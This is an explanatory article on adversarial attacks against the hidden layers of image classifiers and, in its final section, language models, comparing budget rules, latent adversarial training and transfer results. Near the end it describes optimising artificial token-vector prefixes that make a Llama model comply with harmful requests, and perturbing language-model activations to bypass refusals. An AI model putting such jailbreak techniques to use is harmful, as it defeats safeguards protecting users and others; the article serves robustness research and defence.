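# Which Layers and Architectures of Neural Networks Are Most Vulnerable to Attacks on Their Hidden Representations

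## Hidden layers, adversarial perturbations and normalisation

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the next layer. The list that passes between two layers is a hidden representation, also called a "latent representation" or "activations". In a convolutional network, a common design for images, it is a stack of two-dimensional grids called channels, each of which shows how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, it is one vector for every token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in a vision transformer, a patch of the image.

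An attacker who wants a network to give a wrong output can alter its hidden representations directly or change the input to disturb them. Such attacks do much more damage in some layers and architectures than in others, but published studies disagree about which are most vulnerable.

To talk about a particular layer, it helps to cut the network in two after layer $i$. With the notation of Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, the front part is $h_i$, the back part is $g_i$, and

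$$f(x) = g_i(h_i(x)).$$

$h_i(x)$ is the hidden representation at layer $i$, and $g_i$ turns it into the output. At $i = 0$, $h_0(x) = x$ and $g_0$ is the whole network, so an attack on "layer 0" is an ordinary attack on the input. The input and the hidden layers can then share one axis on a graph.

### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers find them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that an imperceptible change to an image could arbitrarily alter a classifier's prediction. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The change, $\delta$, is an adversarial perturbation. The attacker chooses it for its effect on the output, unlike random noise.

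"Slight" needs a measure, and two are standard:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the attacker change every number at once, each by up to the same small amount. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the overall size of the change, which the attacker may spread across many numbers or concentrate in a few. In both cases, the limit is called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$.

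A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its norm and scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They allowed 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after this much larger change because the originals are nearly pure black and white.

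The effect of a perturbation also depends on the number of dimensions. For a single unit that computes the weighted sum $w^\top x$, the worst perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. It shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. If $m$ stays the same, the same $\epsilon$ therefore does more damage in a space with more dimensions. Goodfellow et al. explained adversarial examples in general as the result of many tiny changes that add up because they all push in the same direction. This dependence on dimension also calls for caution when comparing layers of different widths at the same $\epsilon$.

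The same reasoning gives a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output of a network with weights $\theta$ departs from the correct label $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one step of full size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

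If the loss were linear in $x$, this would be the best possible attack under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Real networks bend, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

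where $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this just means clipping each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. On that evidence they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, which is why so many later studies treat PGD as the yardstick.

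The same procedure attacks a hidden layer if $h_i(x)$ replaces $x$ and $g_i$ replaces $f$ in these formulas. The scale of the perturbation does not carry over, because pixels have a known range and a human viewer, whereas activations have neither. Researchers have therefore had to invent a new rule for the budget in each study.

Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, argue that an attacker on a hidden layer should respect a perturbation budget because software can inspect activations, even if people don't. They trained an outlier detector on the hidden representations of five classes of photographs. It flagged 8.65% of clean representations on average, 100% of those carrying large random noise, and only 0.07% of those that PGD had altered within a budget of 0.01. The detector thus flagged the attacked representations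 less often than the clean ones, even though PGD had cut the classifier's accuracy from about 78% to under 1%. The random noise cut accuracy only to about 21%, and it was so large that its detection is no surprise.

Two scores are common. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a more vulnerable network. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants, which may be any wrong label or, for a language model, a particular kind of answer. The two need not add up to 100%. If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly without an attack and 400 under attack, its adversarial accuracy is 40%. Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they would report a success rate of 50%.

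The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs. Mądry and his co-authors state it as a contest between the attacker, who picks $\delta$, and the trainer, who picks the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of examples and updates the weights on the results. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on clean images. With the same architecture, Kumari and colleagues report 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87% after adversarial training. The inner maximisation ranges only over the input. The formula does not directly constrain how $g_i$ behaves when the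 representation at layer $i$ is perturbed, so a network can resist input perturbations and still be vulnerable to perturbations of its hidden layers.

### Normalisation and residual connections

Many networks contain layers whose job is to keep activations on a steady scale. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the best known of them, and with it trained an image classifier to its former accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps. During training, batch normalisation (BN) takes one channel at a time, computes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of its values over all the examples in the batch and all positions in the image, and outputs

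$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \kappa}} + \beta.$$

The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each channel, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Most papers write it as $\epsilon$, which here stands for the budget.)

At test time things are simpler. The network should treat an image the same way whatever else is in the batch, so it replaces the batch statistics with averages stored from training, $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$. The formula then collapses to

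$$y = a x + b, \qquad a = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \kappa}}, \qquad b = \beta - a\,\mathrm{E}[x].$$

At test time, BN applies a fixed scale $a$ and a fixed shift $b$ to each channel, and these stay the same under attack. A perturbation $\delta$ that enters the layer leaves as $a\delta$. If a channel has a stored standard deviation of 0.1 and $\gamma = 1$, a perturbation of 0.03 becomes 0.3, so a budget of 0.03 before the layer is equivalent to a budget of 0.3 after it. One could also remove BN by folding $a$ and $b$ into the weights of a neighbouring layer, and the network would compute exactly the same function. Any effect of BN on robustness must therefore come from the weights and statistics that training with it produces, or from the position and scale of the representation that the attacker perturbs.

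Layer normalisation (LN), which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed and which transformers commonly use, takes its statistics from a single example. For a layer with $H$ units and values $a_1, \dots, a_H$,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} a_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}(a_j - \mu)^2}, \qquad y_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{a_j - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_j.$$

LN performs the same computation in training and at test time, so a perturbation changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as well as the individual values. As Ba and colleagues point out, multiplying all the values by ten leaves the output unchanged. To affect later layers, an attacker therefore has to change the direction of the vector entering LN, not just enlarge it, whereas BN with stored statistics passes the enlargement on.

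Deep networks also rely on residual blocks, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it: $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. ResNets, a standard family of deep convolutional networks, consist mostly of these blocks, usually with BN inside. Without normalisation and with ordinary starting weights, the variance of the activations roughly doubles at every block and training breaks down. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, showed that carefully chosen starting weights can prevent this. Fixup sets the last layer of each block's branch to zero at the start of training, shrinks the branch's other starting weights by a factor that depends on the network's depth, and adds a few scalar biases and multipliers. With it, they could stably train a 10,000-layer network. Fixup is valuable for studying attacks because it lets researchers compare ResNets with and without BN.

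Transformers are built around residual connections. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. McCormick (2025) likens this to an assembly line. A perturbation added to the stream at one layer therefore has a direct path to all later layers, unless a later computation cancels it.

### Two different attacks on the latent space

Papers use the phrase "latent-space attack" for two procedures that test different parts of the network.

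In a direct hidden-layer attack, the attacker adds a perturbation to the activations and the rest of the network runs on the result. He succeeds if

$$\arg\max_k\, g_i(h_i(x) + \delta)_k \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

The front part only supplies the starting vector. The altered vector may be one that no image could produce, so the experiment measures how fragile $g_i$ is on its own.

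In an input attack aimed at a hidden layer, the attacker changes only the input, and the budget applies there, but he chooses the change by what it does to $h_i(x)$. Sabour and colleagues devised an early version. In the formula that *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives for it, the attacker starts from an image $x$, picks a second image $x_g$ as a guide and solves

$$\min_{x'} \|h_i(x') - h_i(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

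The result looks like $x$ to a person but gives every layer after $i$ an input similar to the one $x_g$ would produce. Other versions drop the guide and push the representation as far as possible from where it started. Success depends on how much a small change in the input alters the front part's output, and on whether that alters the back part's output. A layer can look vulnerable in one experiment but not in the other. For example, if the front part damps small changes in the image, an attacker who can only change the input may be unable to exploit a fragile $g_i$.

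The two kinds of attack also require different access. Direct attacks need access to the activations in transit. Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia describe a realistic case in which a phone saves battery and bandwidth by running only the first few layers of a network and sending the hidden representation over a wireless link to a server, which runs the rest. Anyone who can intercept and alter that transmission can mount the attack. A user can also mount a direct attack on a service that accepts embeddings (the vectors into which a language model first turns its tokens) instead of text. Outside such cases, researchers mostly use direct attacks to probe or harden networks.

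An attacker who targets a hidden layer through the input needs the weights of the network's first layers, but no access to the running system beyond the ability to submit an input. These weights are often public. For example, a company may release the first layers of a large model as a feature extractor, and others then add their own final layers and train those on private data. *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (Ghose, Gupta et al., 2023) shows that someone with only the published layers can craft images that defeat the finished classifier, without using any labels.

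### The disagreement

Ghose and his co-authors also give the most definite answer in the literature, that the most vulnerable layers are "batch norm layers situated deeper in the network". Other experiments had different results. Kumari and colleagues attacked the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks directly and found them more vulnerable than the input. Vulnerability generally increased with depth but fell somewhat in the last layers, so the weakest point was somewhere in the middle. But when the same team built an attack that perturbs the image, it worked best when it used layer 1 or 2. According to Ghose and colleagues, an older input attack, Huang and colleagues' Intermediate Level Attack Projection, worked best at roughly 50 to 80% of the network's depth. In the split phone-and-server setting, Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia tried ten attacks on one network, and all ten succeeded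 less often on the hidden representation than on the input.

The confusion goes back almost to the discovery of adversarial examples. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether it is better to perturb the input or the hidden layers during training, and called the results so far "inconsistent". Szegedy's group had found that perturbing hidden layers worked best, in a network whose units saturate, meaning that their outputs cannot exceed a fixed limit. Goodfellow's networks had units with no upper limit, and these learned to make their activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Such a network would withstand a direct attack with perturbations of that size without being more robust in any way that matters to an attacker.

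## Perturbing hidden layers directly in image classifiers

When an experimenter attacks several layers of one network, the size of the perturbation allowed at each layer can determine the result. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, describe a way to rescale a network of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten doesn't change the network's answer for any image. But it makes the activations between the two layers ten times as large, so an attacker has to shift them ten times as far to change the answer. Under a fixed limit on perturbation size, that layer would look much safer than before the rescaling.

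### Choosing a budget for each layer

A linear approximation tells us roughly how far the attacker has to push. Write $z = h_i(x)$ for the representation at layer $i$, and let the margin $m(z) = g_i(z)_y - g_i(z)_k$ be the score of the correct class $y$ minus the score of its strongest rival $k$. The classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. A small perturbation changes it by about

$$m(z+\delta) - m(z) \approx \nabla m(z)^\top \delta.$$

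If the budget is $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, the attacker can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon\,\|\nabla m(z)\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for an $\ell_2$ budget it is the gradient's ordinary length. The smallest perturbation that wipes out the margin is therefore about

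$$\epsilon_i^* \approx \frac{m(z)}{\|\nabla_z m(z)\|_q}.$$

*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses this estimate for both the input and hidden layers. The numerator is the same at every layer because $g_i(h_i(x))$ equals $f(x)$, so all the differences between layers come from the gradient, which depends on the number of units in the layer and their scale. In the factor-of-ten trick, the gradient shrinks tenfold, so $\epsilon_i^*$ grows tenfold.

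The simplest budget rule doesn't account for this and allows the same absolute $\epsilon$ at every layer. A relative rule divides the perturbation's size by the size or spread of the clean activations. Jiang and her co-authors designed their version to predict how well a network will do on new images. It divides the distance by $\sqrt{\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the sum of the variances of the layer's units over the training set, so the factor of ten cancels. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the same idea to classifiers of network traffic. Its "Layer Vulnerability Score" is the change that an input attack causes in a layer's activations, relative to their clean size. A high score means that the front part has amplified the attack, but not necessarily that the back part then gives a wrong answer.

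A third rule sets the hidden budget to match an input attack. The experimenter first attacks the image, records how far the activations move, and then lets the direct attacker move them that far. This ties the budget to a change that an altered image can produce, but the budget can still be far too large, as a small example shows.

Suppose that three hidden units feed the output with weights $(1, 1, 1)$ and that the margin is 1. The output is linear in the units, so the estimate above is exact, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker who perturbs the units directly needs to lower each by $1/3$. Now suppose that an attacker with a budget of 0.1 per pixel perturbs the image instead and lowers the three units by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. The margin drops by 0.95, to 0.05, and the attack fails. If an experimenter sets the hidden budget to the largest of these changes, the direct attacker can lower every unit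 by 0.8. The margin then drops by 2.4 and the attack succeeds, though there may be no image within the input budget that produces this representation.

With the absolute rule, the direct attacker can move each unit by 0.1, which takes 0.3 off the margin and fails. The same layer of the same network is therefore safe under this rule and fragile under the other. The result also depends on how the budget is matched to the observed movement. The $\ell_2$ length of that movement is 0.81, and an attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget can take off 1.40, which is still enough. The average movement is 0.32 per unit, and a budget of that size takes off only 0.95, the same amount that failed before. Matching to the largest movement also gets worse as layers get wider. If an input attack moves one unit in a thousand by 0.8 and barely moves the others, the rule lets the direct attacker move all thousand by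 0.8.

### Attacks on adversarially trained networks

Kumari and colleagues matched to the largest movement. They worked with adversarially trained networks for five image datasets and set the budget at layer $i$ by

$$\epsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_x \|h_i(x) - h_i(x_{\text{adv}})\|_\infty,$$

without stating the constant of proportionality. They then ran PGD on the back parts $g_i$, at layers spaced evenly from the input to the last layer before the class scores. The hidden layers did worse than the input on all the datasets, and the paper calls the late recovery from the decline with depth "peculiar" without explaining it.

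The budget rule is more likely to exaggerate the gap between the input and the hidden layers than any other part of this result. The CIFAR-10 network is a WideResNet-34-10, a residual network with unusually many channels. An image has 3,072 numbers, while the network's first group of blocks outputs 163,840, and the rule lets the attacker change each of them by as much as the input attack changed the most disturbed one. The decline from one hidden layer to the next is harder to attribute to the rule, because the attack did better on later groups even though they output fewer numbers (81,920 and then 40,960). Still, the ratio between the largest change and a typical one could vary with depth, and Kumari and her co-authors do not report it.

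The rule may also contribute to the late recovery. Near the output, much of an input attack's effect is already movement in the direction that lowers the margin, so a direct attacker with a budget of matching size has less to gain by choosing a better direction. Width may be another factor, since pooling reduces the final representation to 640 numbers. Neither explanation has experimental support so far.

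The team also estimated how steeply the back parts respond to small changes. For each test image they added random noise of size $\epsilon_i$ to the representation and took the largest ratio

$$\frac{\|g_i(z') - g_i(z)\|}{\|z' - z\|},$$

an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, which says how much a function can stretch distances near a given point. For the whole network, adversarial training lowered it. For the back parts there was no such pattern. This fits the idea that adversarial training can protect the input by making the front part damp small changes, while the back part stays as steep as before. It is weak evidence, though. Random noise seldom points in the worst direction, so the estimates may lie far below the true constants. The ratio also depends on the scale of the activations, which may differ between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

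### Latent adversarial training

If the back parts are fragile, one can train them to be less so. Kumari and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and fine-tune it for a few passes through the data, a method they call latent adversarial training (LAT). At each step they

1. run PGD on the images and compute the loss $J_{\text{adv}}$ on the results;
2. compute the clean representations at a chosen layer and a budget for that layer by the matched rule;
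3. run PGD on those representations and compute the loss $J_{\text{latent}}$;
4. update the weights to reduce $\omega J_{\text{adv}} + (1-\omega) J_{\text{latent}}$.

An $\omega$ of 0.2 worked best on CIFAR-10, which in the algorithm as printed puts 80% of the weight on the hidden-layer attack. The test afterwards uses an ordinary PGD attack on the image, so it measures whether hardening a hidden layer helps the whole network.

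| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, more adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, LAT | Best layer for LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 53.84% | 11 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 60.23% | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 27.03% | 7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 22.00% | 7 |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 94.21% | 2 |

Accuracy on clean images rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 87.27% to 87.80%, but fell by about two points on Restricted ImageNet. Perturbing the hidden layer with Gaussian noise instead of PGD brought no gain (46.99% on CIFAR-10), and one-step FGSM brought little (48.83%). The benefit therefore comes from finding harmful directions in the hidden space, which takes more than a single gradient step to do well.

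The last column gives only limited evidence of where the networks are weakest. On CIFAR-10, LAT helped more as the team moved it deeper and then less in the last layers, while the accuracy of the back parts followed the opposite pattern. But the CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 networks share an architecture, apart from the output layer, and their best layers range from 7 to 11. The choice of layer also mattered little. When the team picked layer 5, 7, 9 or 11 at random at every training step, the CIFAR-10 network reached 53.50%, only a third of a point below the best single layer. Elsayed and colleagues had earlier seen a similar benefit without singling out any layer. In all their tests, training for a large margin at every layer worked better than doing so at the input alone.

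High accuracy under PGD can also mean that PGD failed to find attacks that exist. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues kept 79.67% accuracy against an improved version of PGD but only 40.22% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The model's output scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss vanished at almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD effective.

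LAT retained most of its accuracy gain under AutoAttack. The released CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 49.12%, compared with the 53.04% that Kumari and colleagues had reported under 100-step PGD. The original adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 44.04%, compared with a reported 47.04%. LAT therefore led Mądry's model by 5.1 points under AutoAttack, whereas it had led the Kumari team's own baseline by 6.9 points under 100-step PGD. The baselines are different models, but RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, lists the same architecture for LAT and Mądry's model. By contrast, the accuracy of another defence that reshapes hidden representations, by Mustafa and colleagues, fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28% under AutoAttack.

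LAT's figure is modest by current standards. In April 2026 the model ranked 76th of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, whose leader kept 73.71% accuracy under attack with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. But LAT does show that the fragility of the back parts matters for ordinary attacks on images, since training against it made those attacks harder.

### Networks split between two devices

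Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite ranking. They attacked VGG16 (a convolutional network without residual connections), ResNet50 and ResNet152 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, testing each network with and without a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses the representation. Engineers often add a bottleneck where a network is split between a phone and a server.

They set the attack budget in absolute terms, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change each pixel or activation by up to the same $\epsilon$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, $\epsilon$ limits the mean squared change per pixel or activation. They justify the equal budgets as comparing input and hidden layers at the same level of distortion, and they expect hidden representations to always be safer, based on an information-theoretic argument.

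The paper's best-known figures are that attacks on compressed representations succeed 57% less often on average and 88% less often at best. Both are differences in percentage points, and both come from a single network, ResNet152 with a bottleneck, at $\epsilon = 0.01$. Success averaged 87% on the input and about 30% on the hidden representation. The Triangle Attack had the largest drop, from 96.5% to 8.5%. Some attacks did much better. N-Attack, which learns a distribution of noise from the network's scores, still succeeded 61.8% of the time.

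Some of the low figures may reflect the attacks' limits more than the layer's robustness. The Triangle Attack, which searches among low-frequency patterns, and Square Attack, which changes square patches and reached 8.2%, were both designed for images. Zhang and his co-authors suggest that such restricted searches work poorly in a compressed space. That seems plausible, but it would not protect the layer from an attacker who searches differently.

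Results for the six architectures show how much the bottleneck contributes. These are the success rates of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.003:

| Network | Input | Hidden layer, no bottleneck | Hidden layer, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 1.6% |
| ResNet50 | 92.9% | 62.9% | 2.2% |
| ResNet152 | 88.2% | 42.7% | 5.0% |

(The input column is for the networks without a bottleneck, and adding one changed these figures by less than six points.) Even without compression, the hidden layers were safer than the input, but most were still vulnerable. The bottleneck prevented nearly all of the remaining successful attacks. It was less reliable under an $\ell_2$ budget, where PGD still succeeded 59.9% of the time on the compressed representation of ResNet152, but only 5.0% of the time on that of VGG16.

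JPEG compression and quantisation reduce the amount of data to send without adding a bottleneck, a narrow layer with fewer dimensions. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the Triangle Attack succeeded on almost 100% of the representations treated in these ways, the same as on the input, but on only about 13% with four kinds of bottleneck. The linear estimate predicts this drop, because fewer dimensions give the attacker fewer small changes to add up.

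However, making a bottleneck too narrow can make a classifier more vulnerable. A bottleneck with 12 channels cut the success rate of MIM, a relative of PGD, from 99.3% to 34.2% at $\epsilon = 0.01$, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Narrowing it further to three channels reduced clean accuracy by seven points and raised MIM's success rate slightly, to 37.7%, and N-Attack's from 47.1% to 60.3%. A representation that has lost too much information leaves smaller margins, which are easier to overcome.

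One row of these results looks suspicious. With the 12-channel bottleneck, $\ell_2$ PGD succeeded on 59.7% of images at $\epsilon = 0.003$, 60.1% at 0.01 and 60.5% at 0.03. A tenfold increase in the budget should help an effective attack more than this. The small gain suggests that something else limited the attack, such as its step size or vanishing gradients, and that a better attack would have succeeded more often.

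The team also varied the split point in VGG16 and ResNet152, again using $\ell_\infty$ PGD. Both networks have five blocks of layers, and the attacks targeted the outputs of the first, third and fifth blocks.

| Network and budget | Input | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, $\epsilon = 0.003$ | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16, $\epsilon = 0.015$ | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
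| ResNet152, $\epsilon = 0.003$ | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152, $\epsilon = 0.015$ | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

Deeper layers were less vulnerable in both networks, whereas Kumari and colleagues had found that vulnerability increased with depth through most of the network. At the larger perturbation budget, almost every attack at the input or after the first or third block succeeded, and only the last block was clearly less vulnerable. ResNet152 was more vulnerable than VGG16 after the first and third blocks but less vulnerable after the last, so any ranking of architectures from these data depends on which layer is perturbed.

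Both depth and layer size change along the rows. The first block of each network outputs 5.33 times as many numbers as the image contains, while the last outputs a third as many in VGG16 and two thirds as many in ResNet152. The smaller size could explain some of the last block's robustness, but not the first block's. With more numbers to perturb, the first block should be easier to attack than the image, unless the margin responds much less to each number. We would expect this if the activations are on a larger scale than the pixels, in which case an absolute budget would make the block look more robust than it is. The paper doesn't report how large the activations are, so it's hard to say how much of the result this explains.

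### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences in budget, bottleneck and training could explain why the experiments disagree. The bottleneck cannot be the main cause, because Zhang and colleagues also found hidden layers safer than the input in plain networks. It does widen the gap between hidden layers and the input, and it accounts for much of the headline figure.

In ordinary networks, PGD succeeded on 88 to 99% of images when it attacked the input, so a hidden layer could hardly have been more vulnerable. Adversarial training protects the input, so the hidden layers could become the weak point. Zhang and his co-authors also tested two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, and the hidden layer was still harder to attack than the input in both. In one, made with a fast training method called FastAT, PGD succeeded on 7.9% of inputs and 3.1% of hidden representations. In the other,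 it succeeded on 14.6% of inputs and 1.0% of hidden representations.

The budget is the most likely remaining explanation. In the three-unit example, the attacker could move each unit by 0.1 under the absolute rule and by 0.8 under the matched rule, which was enough to reverse the outcome. Something similar probably happened here, because an absolute budget doesn't account for any amplification by the front part, while a budget that matches the largest movement lets the attacker move every unit by that amplified amount at once. Neither group applied both rules to the same networks, which would be needed to check this.

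A stronger attack in the same paper replaces the usual loss with one based on the margin, adds a term that rewards moving a hidden representation far from its clean value, and runs for 100 steps. On ordinary ResNet50, at $\epsilon = 0.003$, it succeeded on 100% of both inputs and hidden representations, so attacking the hidden layer no longer had an advantage. On the FastAT network, it succeeded on 97.4% of inputs and 28.3% of hidden representations. The 97.4% is odd because PGD succeeded on only 7.9% of inputs on the same network with the same budget. By comparison, when AutoAttack replaced weaker attacks on a CIFAR-10 model trained with FastAT, accuracy fell only from 46.06% to 43.21%. The datasets and budgets differ, but a jump of almost 90 points deserves an independent check before anyone relies on it.

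The right rule also depends on what the attacker can change. An attacker who alters a transmission between a phone and a server is limited by what the server's checks let through, so a budget relative to the natural spread of the activations makes sense. If the attacker can only change the image, success under a matched budget shows a possible weakness that still needs to be tested by attacking the image itself.

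Layer-by-layer measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly track the effects of an attack on the image instead of perturbing the layers directly, so they do not settle the dispute. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that cancelling an attack's effect in the first layer of a vision transformer restored high accuracy, while cancelling it only in late layers left accuracy near zero. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that the features of attacked images drift from the right class to the wrong one across the layers, and calls the final layers "weakly robust". These results are compatible, even though the first points to early layers and the second to late ones, because a disturbance can enter early and change the predicted class only near the end. Neither result shows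 how large a direct perturbation a given layer would withstand.

### Attacks that do not carry over to another network

Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether perturbations to hidden layers also transfer between networks. They trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed, to about 95% accuracy. For 20 images of one class, they looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They added it either to the images or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, and optimised it on one to seven of the networks at a time.

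The hidden-layer perturbations worked on the networks the team had made them for, but rarely on others. Larger budgets made them stronger on the original networks, but neither larger budgets nor optimising on more networks at once improved transfer. Only layer 1 perturbations occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much that early. Image perturbations transferred well, with success rates similar to or slightly lower than those on the original networks.

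A simple model shows how this can happen. Let one network compute $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a hidden representation with $H$ numbers. Build a second network with the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. The two cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any attack on the input has the same effect on both. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation of the first network's representation is $\delta = \epsilon\, w/\|w\|_2$. Added to the second network's representation, it has only a fraction of the effect,

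$$R = \frac{w^\top Q w}{\|w\|_2^2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random $Q$, $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 512 hidden units that is 3.5%, and half the time the perturbation pushes the output the wrong way for the attacker.

Gupta and her co-authors acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. They also tested whether attacks transfer between models with matching representations, as they should if mismatched representations prevent transfer. In language models, they optimised a prefix of 80 artificial token vectors that made one model comply with harmful requests. The prefix seldom worked on independently developed models with vectors of the same length, but it did work across 13 versions of a single Llama model that the team had saved while fine-tuning it on different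 data. The average cosine between the representations of any two of these versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

This means that a direct attack on a hidden layer requires access to the target network or a closely related one. But if a perturbation fails on a second network, that does not mean the same layer is any safer there, since a new attack may find another direction that works just as well. In the rotation model, such a direction is certain to exist under an $\ell_2$ budget, because the rotated weights have the same length as the originals and so the smallest successful perturbation has the same size in both networks.

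Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, a layer's measured robustness can change even when the network computes the same function. Rotating the three-unit example so that the weights $(1, 1, 1)$ become $(1.73, 0, 0)$ forces the attacker to move the one unit with a nonzero weight by 0.58, instead of moving each of the three units by 0.33. An $\ell_\infty$ measurement of a hidden layer therefore depends partly on how the network spreads information over its units, which may vary from one training run to the next. Both Kumari's curves and most of Zhang's results use $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and neither paper compares several training runs of the same network. Gupta's ten copies would be well suited to measuring this variation, but the published experiment compares source and target networks, not the perturbation sizes at which layers fail.

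## Perturbing hidden layers directly in language models

One practical reason to attack a language model's hidden layers is that its text input is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with another from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out that the attacker therefore can't follow a gradient through the text itself. The vectors that the model computes from the tokens are continuous, so FGSM and PGD apply to them just as they do to an image classifier's activations.

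The drawback of perturbing hidden layers directly is that an altered vector may not correspond to any text. Success is also harder to score than in image classification, where the label either changes or doesn't. Experimenters either require an exact output or use a second model to judge whether the answer complies with a request the first model would normally refuse.

### Controlling the first token vectors

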